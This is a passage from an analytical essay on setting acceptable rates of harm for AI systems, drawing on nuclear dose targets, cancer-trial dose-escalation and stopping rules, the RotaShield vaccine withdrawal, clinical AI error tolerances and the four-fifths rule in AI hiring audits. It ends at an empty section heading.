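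The charge of excessive caution has better evidence behind it. ONR's target for the radiation dose to a member of the public from a nuclear site in normal operation is 0.02 millisieverts a year. According to Fingleton, regulators assume that any dose raises the risk of death in proportion, by 5% per sievert, so a one-in-a-million risk corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, which is 130 times the target.

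Defenders say the target only tells inspectors when to stop asking for more. Fingleton answers that operators and inspectors treat it as a real target. ONR also admits that estimates of the risk had not changed much when it lowered its dose targets in 2006. It lowered them in line with a fall in the industry's average doses.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepts that 0.02 millisieverts is too cautious. The government kept the three bands and the legal dose limits but promised an expert panel to define the bands for nuclear sites. It also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to finalise any changes by the end of 2026. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects to publish its revised safety principles in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

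Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping its 50-year-old equivalent of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told him that the principle was fair but had forced companies into ever stricter measures. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the industry also complains of a "double standard", because regulators control tiny doses from planned activities but not the doses people get from food or flights.

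This criticism is mostly about risks close to one in a million, and many measured AI harms are far more common. The benefits software in the first section wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims, which is 10,000 times that rate, although a wrongful flag is much less serious than a death. Anthropic's biology safeguards may be a closer parallel to the nuclear case, since they blocked so many harmless questions that the company loosened them within two months.

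Fingleton also argues that ALARP obstructs innovation. The safety features of the latest plant tend to become the standard for the next one, even when the risk has not grown. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor in Britain, some inspectors objected to how high workers would have to lift spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit from Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR accepted the original design after a long and expensive delay.

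But ALARP lets operators choose how to reduce a risk, which should suit new technology better than detailed rules would. Fingleton partly blames operators who add safety measures because that seems easier than arguing with the regulator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

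### What does not transfer to unjust treatment

HSE's numerical limits cover only death, which people agree on how to define and which Britain has long recorded by industry. Unjust treatment has no such agreed definition or comparable records. Two caseworkers may disagree about whether a fraud flag was wrongful if the claimant made an honest mistake on a form. The agency may also learn that a flag was wrongful only if the claimant appeals and wins, so even the figure of 400 in the worked example would be hard to establish.

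Koessler and colleagues think numerical risk limits should inform decisions about advanced AI but not determine them, because risk estimates are unreliable and companies have a reason to underestimate the risk. They were writing about dangers like large cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which there are few past cases to count. Wrongful flags are common enough to sample, so the harder problem is agreeing on which flags are wrongful.

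HSE lets concerns about fairness override numerical risk estimates, even for deaths. In the late 1990s the public's risk of dying in a gas incident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which HSE considers broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although deaths had been rare. A failure budget for unjust treatment has to quantify the same kind of concern that leads HSE to set its estimates aside. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three bands even to risks that no one can quantify, but regulators have to sort those risks by judgement.

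The EU's AI Act also sorts systems into risk categories, mainly by what they are for. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, match these categories to the bands, with banned uses as unacceptable, high and limited risks as tolerable, and minimal risks as broadly acceptable. The Act requires the residual risk of high-risk systems to be "acceptable" but gives no number. Novelli and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis fits the Act badly, because it usually relies on market prices while the Act protects fundamental rights. They propose scoring how much a restriction interferes with one value and how important the competing value is, then comparing the two. Some philosophers deny that rights can be weighed at all. Even if the method is accepted, someone must choose the scores, which is the same difficulty as choosing V.

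Deliberate misuse is even harder to budget for. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security threats, because an intelligent attacker plans and adapts in ways that a probability cannot represent. Scammers on a social network also adapt, so last month's rate of harm may be a poor predictor of next month's. Wrongful fraud flags should be more predictable, at least while the software and the claimants stay much the same.

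## How does medicine decide that harm to patients is too frequent?

Before treating the first patient in a cancer trial, researchers list the side effects that would be too severe, called dose-limiting toxicities, and decide how many patients may suffer them before the dose stops rising. Many early trials count these toxicities with the "3+3" design, which tests a drug on three patients at a time.

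### The 3+3 design

*A Phase I study of pazopanib in combination with gemcitabine*, a trial of two cancer drugs given together, used the usual form of the design. Three patients got the lowest dose, and the researchers watched them through the first cycle of treatment. The next step depended on how many had a dose-limiting toxicity.

| Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | Next step |
|---|---|
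| None of the first three | Give the next three patients a higher dose |
| One of the first three | Give three more patients the same dose |
| One of six | Give the next three patients a higher dose |
| Two or more, out of three or six | Stop raising the dose and try a lower or intermediate one |

These rules have all five parts of a failure budget. The failure class is the list of toxicities, which in this trial included a platelet count below 25,000 and a treatment delay of more than three weeks. The unit of exposure is patients, the ceiling is one in six, the time window is the first cycle, and the consequence is a lower dose. The consequence can also be harsher. The bowel cancer trial in *Phase I study of the safety, tolerability, and potential therapeutic dose* (2025) would have ended if two of the first three patients had a dose-limiting toxicity at the starting dose.

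Trials with the same ceiling on how often patients are harmed can allow very different amounts of suffering, because they count different side effects. *Phase I Clinical Trial on Pleural Mesothelioma* (2024), a plan for a trial in a cancer of the lung's lining, accepts dose-limiting toxicities in up to 33% of patients, or two in six. *A phase I and pharmacological study of the matrix metalloproteinase inhibitor BB-3644* also let the dose rise after two of six patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, but it counted even moderate side effects because those could stop patients from taking the drug long term.

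With so few patients, luck matters a lot. If a dose harms a proportion p of patients, its chance of passing the one-in-six rule is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed. The second is the chance that one of them is harmed but none of the next three is. A dose that harms 10% of patients passes about 91% of the time, and one that harms half of them passes 17% of the time. *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* describes a liver cancer trial in which none of the first 12 patients, spread over three doses, had a dose-limiting toxicity. The researchers chose the highest dose for a larger group. After two patients in that group developed a dangerous shortage of platelets, the researchers cut the dose, but 16 patients had already started on it.

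### Stopping rules and monitoring committees

Larger trials usually compare patients on the new treatment with a control group, because many harms also happen without the treatment. Their stopping rules state in advance what results would end the trial early. Twelve heart attacks among 1,000 older patients on a new drug would make it look dangerous if a control group of the same size had 4, but harmless if it had 11.

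In a blinded trial, though, the doctors and the sponsor (usually the drug's maker) don't know who is getting which treatment, so a data monitoring committee reviews the results for them. A draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), describes how these committees should work. The sponsor generally appoints the members, but they should have no other financial ties to it or to its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. A written charter, ideally agreed before the trial starts, sets out when the committee meets, what data it sees and what it can recommend.

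The committee can recommend stopping a trial, but the sponsor makes the decision. The committee can also suggest smaller changes, such as lowering the dose, excluding patients at higher risk, or telling everyone in the trial about a newly discovered danger.

Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. This makes false alarms more likely, especially since the committee checks the data repeatedly, but the FDA considers the lower standard usually appropriate. But if a treatment seems to be working, the committee may want a more precise estimate of a side effect before deciding whether to stop the trial. For this reason, the FDA wants committees to see data on benefits as well as harms.

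AI operators could copy the charter and the rules on conflicts of interest, but they often lack a control group. Some people who harm themselves after confiding in a chatbot during a crisis would have done so anyway, so a count of these cases doesn't show how many the chatbot caused.

### Why there is no single acceptable rate

Patients with advanced cancer may accept a one in three chance of a severe side effect because the alternative is often death. *Regional Chemotherapy in Locally Advanced Pancreatic Cancer* lets patients who tolerate one dose move up to a higher one because their disease is deadly and has no effective treatment. For healthy babies, a risk more than a thousand times smaller has been enough to end the use of a vaccine.

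In August 1998, the US approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In earlier trials of several rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked, compared with 1 of 4,633 on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As a precaution, the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect.

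By July 1999 a national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants vaccinated with RotaShield. The CDC noted that month that the manufacturer had distributed about 1.8 million doses, and it told doctors to postpone vaccination while it investigated. It found that the risk rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose, or one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. In October its advisory committee stopped recommending the vaccine and the manufacturer withdrew it.

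Counting hospital stays alone would have favoured the vaccine. Rotavirus put more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40, according to the CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. With about 4 million births a year, that is roughly 125 hospital stays for every 10,000 children, and in trials the vaccine had prevented almost all such stays. The CDC explained its decision by citing the severity of the obstruction and the alternative of oral rehydration (drinking fluids to replace those lost), which was thought to prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus.

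The CDC also warned that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did more damage. Suppose the virus kills 20 of every 10,000 children in a poor country, and the vaccine prevents half of those deaths. If the vaccine caused obstructions as often there as in the United States, it would save 10 lives for every one or two obstructions, so it would be worth using even if every obstruction were fatal.

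The trial of RotaTeq, RotaShield's successor, included 71,725 infants, about five times as many as the earlier trials combined. The CDC found no significant increase in obstructions within 42 days of vaccination, according to American Family Physician (2007).

For AI that advises clinicians, the limit also depends on who might catch its mistakes. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) simulated nurses working with an AI adviser. To keep the final error rate below 10%, the AI had to be right 89% of the time when it advised novices on complex tasks, but only 81% when it advised experienced nurses on simple ones. The simulation used data about people who were not nurses, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure.

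### What error rate people accept from AI

A hospital team in Copenhagen was surprised by how sceptical they became when an AI system misread its first patient's X-ray, even though its task, diagnosing osteoarthritis of the knee, was low-risk. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team then polled radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators at a staff meeting in February 2022. They asked how often human staff could make mistakes on these X-rays, and then how often AI could. On average, the 44 people in the analysis accepted an error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

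The AI's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, so it would have exceeded both limits. Many human readers would have exceeded them too, since their error rates on a similar task ranged from 10% to 14%. Staff may not have known how often their colleagues were wrong.

The poll was small and informal, and everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have affected their answers about AI. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded a 45th person, who had accepted 30% for humans and 80% for AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI and shrink the gap by more than a quarter.

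Other groups also want AI to meet a high standard. In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), at least 65% of the German surgeons surveyed wanted AI that screens for disease to match or beat an average specialist with 10 to 15 years of experience. They wanted an even higher standard for AI that helps choose treatments. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), 30.3% of Australian dermatologists said AI should make no more errors than the best dermatologist.

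*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) reports that Swedish women interviewed about breast screening were much more forgiving of radiologists than of AI, because they thought it was human to make mistakes. Two of them gave the stronger reason that a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers, while a fault in an AI system could repeat the same miss everywhere the system is used. This is a good reason to worry about AI even if its average error rate is the same as a radiologist's.

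Some studies have found no double standard. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2020 study by Juravle and colleagues in which participants trusted AI doctors less than human ones, especially for serious diseases, but did not hold them to a higher standard of performance. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026), people with an eye disease ranked ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The error rate and a second check mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision, and they hardly cared whether the checker was human. Some wrote that AI should not be used at all, but the overall rankings did not support that view.

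The ranking study is probably a better guide to what patients would choose, because they had to trade accuracy against other things they wanted. A question like the one in Copenhagen lets people ask for fewer errors without giving anything up.

People may also change their minds once they have experienced the errors. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) followed the introduction of software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Beforehand, radiologists and radiographers expected too many false positives but thought they would accept them, since they preferred false positives to missed cancers. After they started using the software, few found the number acceptable. An operator that sets a budget from a survey should therefore repeat the survey after people have used the system.

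### What regulators have asked of clinical AI

The FDA has not set a maximum error rate for medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026, after advisory meetings in 2024 and 2025, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The paper sorts uses of AI by how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It does not specify how much scrutiny each combination of independence and potential harm needs, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

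The FDA suggests comparing a device with clinicians instead of using a fixed rate. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible standards: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The second is easier to meet, since half of clinicians are better than the median. The Copenhagen system might have met it with a 13% error rate, although the hospital's staff wanted 6.8%.

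According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, the FDA would also count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors, so a chatbot could not pass by sending every patient to the emergency department. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if its maker monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring of the RotaShield vaccine caught a harm that the trials had not established, but only after many more infants had received it.

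Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper doesn't explain how developers should work out the pass marks for their tests. An answer may take a while, though the FDA has since made AI a priority for guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Utah limits how often an AI that renews prescriptions can disagree with physicians. The state waives some laws so that companies can test AI in medical care, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes its pilots with four companies as of October 2026. One of them, Legion, uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires a physician to check the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out, and the AI's decisions must match the physician's more than 98% of the time, which allows at most 4 disagreements. Physicians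 review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions go out. The AI's decisions must match theirs more than 99% of the time, which allows at most 9 disagreements, before the company can move to monthly spot checks.

This is close to a complete failure budget, but it counts disagreements rather than harms. If the AI refuses a renewal that a doctor would have approved, the patient may have to wait an extra day. If it approves a drug that has become dangerous for the patient, the patient may end up in hospital. Each counts as one disagreement. A mistake that the AI and the doctor both make doesn't count.

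Doctronic, another company in the Utah programme, uses AI to renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 drugs. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company reports no adverse events and 97% agreement with doctors, which would fall short of the 98% Utah requires of Legion. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received between January and September. Doctronic's own physicians do the reviewing, whereas a trial's monitoring committee should have no such tie to the company.

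About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents. It said the disagreements Doctronic had analysed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The Utah Medical Board (2026), which the state had not consulted, called for the pilot's suspension. It warned that without a proper assessment, patients could stay on outdated or less effective drugs for months or years. Such harm would be slow to show up in incident reports. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

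### Where the comparison with patients fails

Patients in a trial normally agree to take part after someone explains the risks. A benefits claimant whose application goes through fraud-detection software usually has no such choice, because refusing would mean giving up the money. Chatbot users are more like trial patients, since they choose to use the product, but few of them know how often it gives dangerous answers.

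US regulations generally let sponsors decide whether a trial needs a monitoring committee. The rule is stricter for emergency research on patients who may be unable to consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. Researchers can treat these patients without consent only if an independent committee monitors the trial, among other conditions. By the same reasoning, an AI system that judges people without their consent needs more outside scrutiny than one they choose to use.

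Patients also usually stand to benefit from the treatment that puts them at risk. Even the first patients in early cancer trials might be helped, though their doses may be too low to work. An honest claimant gains almost nothing from a wrongful fraud flag, while the savings go to the agency and taxpayers. The high tolerance for side effects in cancer treatment is therefore a poor guide to how many wrongful flags are acceptable. RotaShield is a better comparison, because the infants it harmed were healthy and most of them would never have needed hospital treatment for rotavirus. But each vaccinated child still got some protection in return for the risk.

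The other major difference is follow-up. RotaShield's side effect, a bowel obstruction, was discovered because it put babies in hospital, usually soon after vaccination, and doctors had a system for reporting it. A claimant whose payments stop will notice, but may not know that software was responsible. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects may never suspect a mistake, so the employer would have to re-examine a sample of rejected applications to find out how often wrongful rejections happen.

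## How much inequality between groups does a fairness tolerance permit?

An employer can check its hiring for unfairness by comparing how often it selects people from different groups, even if it doesn't know which applicants it wrongly rejected. Under the "four-fifths rule", which American regulators have used since 1978, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

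Suppose an employer tests 100 men and 100 women, and selects 60 men and 45 women. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, or 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75. That is below the 0.8 threshold, so the test fails. If the employer had selected 48 women, the ratio would be 0.8 and the test would pass.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted together. An employer that falls below 0.8 isn't automatically liable. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, someone who sues must first show that a particular hiring practice causes unequal results, which lawyers call disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by proving it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer loses if it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less unequal results. A fire service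 whose strength test rejects more women than men might keep the test if firefighters need that much strength.

### Large gaps and lucky gaps

When few people apply, a low impact ratio may be due to luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of hiring software, therefore count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also statistically significant. Their test is:

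z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the employer treated the groups alike, z would be 1.96 or more away from zero only about 5% of the time. The two tests can disagree, as these invented cases show.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
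|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 8.9 |

The first employer's gap is large but could easily be due to chance. The third employer selected 2,000 fewer people from one group than from the other, a small gap that is almost certainly real. If it selected 50,000 people from the first group, it could select only 40,000 from the second and still pass the four-fifths rule.

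AI makes the third case more common, because one vendor may screen millions of people. At that scale almost any difference is statistically significant, so nearly every system would fail a tolerance based on significance alone. But a tolerance based only on the ratio would allow thousands of lost opportunities.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the operator counts. The moderation tool in the first section was eleven times as likely to take down an innocent post in the minority dialect. But it left up 94.5% of those posts, against 99.5% in the majority dialect, and comparing those figures gives an impact ratio of 0.95, which passes easily. For a rare harm, the operator should therefore compare how often each group suffers it. That ratio can still mislead, because it doesn't reflect how common the harm is. Wrongful-flag rates of 2 and 1 per 10,000 claims differ by a larger ratio than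 rates of 15% and 10%, though the second gap affects far more people.

### Gaps in error rates

An impact ratio compares how often a system selects people from different groups, but it doesn't measure whether the system's decisions were correct. To find out whether the system makes more mistakes about one group than another, the operator has to compare the groups' error rates. For the benefits agency, the false positive rate is the share of honest claims that its software flags, and the false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses. An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups' rates for the same kind of error.

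The agency might also care how reliable its flags are, meaning the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. It would probably like its software to have equal error rates and equally reliable flags for every group, but it generally can't have both if the groups have different rates of fraud.

Suppose the agency receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In each group, the software catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, so the error rates are equal.

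| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 900 | 800 |
| Frauds flagged (80%) | 80 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged (10%) | 90 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 160 of 240, or 67% |

A flag on someone in group A is more likely to be wrong than right, while two in three flags on group B are right. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If b is a group's base rate, then:

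correct flags ÷ wrong flags = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − false negative rate) ÷ false positive rate]

If both groups have the same error rates, the second bracket is the same for both. The first bracket is larger for the group with more fraud, so that group's flags are more reliable, except in two extreme cases. If the software never flags an honest claim, every flag is right in both groups, and if it never catches a fraud, every flag is wrong in both.

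The agency could make the flags equally reliable by raising the operating threshold for group A. Suppose the software then flags 60 of that group's frauds and 30 of its honest claims. Two in three flags are now correct in both groups. But an honest person in group B is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A (10% against 3.3%). The software also misses 40% of group A's frauds, compared with 20% of group B's.

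A promise of "no more than a five-point gap between groups" is therefore incomplete without a specified measure. With the figures in the table, the agency keeps the promise for error rates, where the gap is zero, but not for the reliability of flags, where the gap is 20 points. It also misses the limit for how often each group gets flagged, because the software flags 17% of claims from group A and 24% from group B, a seven-point gap.

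The best gap to limit depends on which error does more harm. It is probably the gap in false positive rates for the benefits agency, and the gap in false negative rates for a hospital that uses software to find patients who need extra care. The reliability of flags matters most when officials treat a flag as near-proof of guilt.

All these calculations assume that the agency knows who committed fraud. If it has investigated group B more closely in the past, its records may show more fraud there for that reason alone. A rule that relies on recorded fraud would then carry the old bias into the new error rates.

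### When a system is "fair enough"

If some inequality is unavoidable, somebody has to decide which kind to accept. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue in *Fair-Enough AI* that governments have mostly avoided this decision. In official frameworks, governments promise accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without ranking them, and then criticise particular systems for falling short on one. *Fair-Enough AI* points out that the EU's 144-page AI Act protects several of these values but sets neither minimum levels nor an order of priority.

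They illustrate the problem with a court that wants software to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. It has three tools to choose from:

| Tool | Accuracy | Errors across groups | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fairly high | Overstates risk more often for Black and male defendants | None mentioned |
| B | Slightly lower for every group | No bias by race or gender | None mentioned |
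| C | As high as A | As neutral as B | Uses more sensitive personal data |

Suppose tool A wrongly rates 8% of white defendants and 12% of Black defendants as dangerous, while tool B does so for 13% of each group. Tool B closes the gap by making more mistakes about both groups, including the Black defendants whom equality was meant to help. A tolerance that limited only the gap would still favour tool B. If the court also capped these errors at 12% for each group, tool B would fail, and the court would have to choose between a wider gap and a greater loss of privacy.

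Bambauer and Zarsky also ask whether the answer changes if judges who work without a score are less accurate and more biased than any of the three tools. All three would then pass the French railways' "at least as good" rule, so the rule would not help the court choose between them.

In their own view, developers should make the trade-offs deliberately, and where the law sets no clear priority, an algorithm is "fair enough" if its developer has weighed the competing values carefully. This doesn't excuse disparities that a better design could reduce. One hospital algorithm used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how sick they were. Black patients had often declined treatment, for financial and other reasons, so they looked healthier than equally sick white patients, and doctors offered them less care. A better measure of sickness could reduce the bias without making the predictions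 worse.

Other cases are harder to judge. A White House document on AI rights criticised a lender for charging graduates of historically Black colleges more to refinance their student loans. The study behind this example compared fictional borrowers from Howard University, New Mexico State University and New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the accusation of racial bias would hold if the lender offered Howard graduates the same rates as graduates of a mostly white university with similar entry standards and career prospects. They also ask whether Black borrowers default less often than white borrowers on the same terms, which would suggest that the lender overestimates the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

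Bambauer and Zarsky are right that an operator can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and that it should choose one before critics do. Their standard works less well as a limit on harm, because it applies to how the developer made the trade-off rather than to how much inequality remains. A developer could meet it by thinking hard about a large gap and then keeping it. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a developer had run out of ways to reduce bias without making something else worse, or had stopped looking.

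### A hiring tool that passed on average

An operator must choose which decisions to group together, as well as how large a gap to allow. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained data on 4.2 million job applications that software from one vendor, pymetrics, had screened between 2018 and 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played online games that were supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Employers usually rejected the rest without a human looking at them.

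With all positions combined, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics researchers had found in an earlier analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position where at least 30 applicants had given their race.

| Group | Recommended overall | Impact ratio overall | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
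| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

About 26% of all applications from Black people, and 15% of those from Asian people, went to positions where the software had an adverse impact on their group. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, nearly 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained how an average can hide this. She gave the hypothetical example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job. The model selects 60% of group A and 45% of group B for warehouse jobs, and 45% of group A and 60% of group B for finance jobs. Each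 kind of job has an impact ratio of 0.75 and fails. Across both kinds, however, the model selects 52.5% of each group, for a perfect ratio of 1.

Testing each position separately means running hundreds of tests, and some will show gaps by chance. The researchers therefore used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions they report to 5%. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to regulators, who can choose which employers to investigate. They also expect their results to understate the problem, partly because about 60% of applicants didn't give their race.

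None of this proves that any employer broke the law. The study didn't test whether the games predict job performance, so an employer might still be able to justify its results. But it does show that intending to be fair gives little protection against unequal results. The models used no explicit information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

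A vendor could treat every racial group identically and still shut the same people out of job after job, and no comparison between groups would detect it. In the same data, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions got no recommendation, which is more than chance would predict. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so different employers used the same results, and 42 models served more than one company. When the researchers reran a sample of applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed to apply for 25 positions to cut the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

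### New York's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary that includes the impact ratios by sex and by race. The law as passed sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The figure might, however, help a rejected applicant who sued under another law.

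This gives employers a reason to avoid publishing anything. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that the law had done little, because employers can decide whether it applies to them. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't cover its software.

The published ratios may also be averages like those that hid the gaps at pymetrics. The city's guidance describes a vendor that gives an auditor data from many employers. A bank could then publish a good ratio that was due in large part to data from the vendor's warehouse clients. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate a ratio for each position instead. This would expose more of the gaps, though small employers might have too few applicants per position for the ratios to be reliable.

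Courts are still deciding who is liable for a biased hiring tool. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after failing to get more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. Bana thinks the hiring company still carries the legal risk. If so, an employer that relies on its vendor's overall ratio is taking a legal risk, because that ratio may poorly reflect the results for its own jobs.

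### Hidden barriers or quotas

The best argument for measuring results by group is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case in which looking only for a racist motive would have missed a barrier to Black workers. An electricity company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately kept out Black applicants and employees. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

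The main argument against a numerical tolerance is that employers will meet it by favouring people according to race or sex. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, makes this argument at length. It cites a 1989 ruling in which the Supreme Court warned that many employers who had to explain raw statistical gaps would see racial quotas as their only practical option.

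Quotas are tempting because they are an easy way to meet a fairness tolerance. The employer that selected 60 men and 45 women could pass the four-fifths rule by selecting any three more women or rejecting any four of the men, though neither change would make its test better at finding good workers.

Similarly, New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the case as proof that the threat of these lawsuits puts pressure on employers even where they would not be liable.

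Defenders of the rule can reply that Title VII lets an employer keep a test with a poor ratio if the test is related to the job. New Haven could have defended its exam this way. The reply is good in principle, but it works only if employers would rather pay for a study of their test, and perhaps a lawsuit, than quietly adjust the results.

The opinion also says that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, which would make the pressure almost universal. The pymetrics data suggest that this is an exaggeration if disparate impact is measured by the four-fifths rule combined with a significance test. Even without the significance test, more than 80% of positions showed no adverse impact on Black applicants, the group most affected. But pymetrics had built its models to avoid adverse impact, so ordinary hiring may do worse.

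The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. Employers would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups, and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

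That approach fits AI badly. A model has no motives, and the company that trained it may have sincerely tried to make it fair, as pymetrics did. If liability depends on probable intent, most of the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found would probably be lawful, however many people they affected. The opinion may even make it legally risky to remove bias. Under it, a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and a vendor that adjusts its models to keep impact ratios above 0.8 would seem to have that purpose.

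Employers have the most reason to use quotas when they are penalized for a ratio below 0.8. They have less reason to adjust the results if a ratio below 0.8 instead requires them to investigate the test and lets them keep it if it predicts good work. The Guidelines are closer to the second approach, since they let an employer keep a test with an adverse impact once it has shown the test to be valid.

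### The rule's legal standing in December 2026

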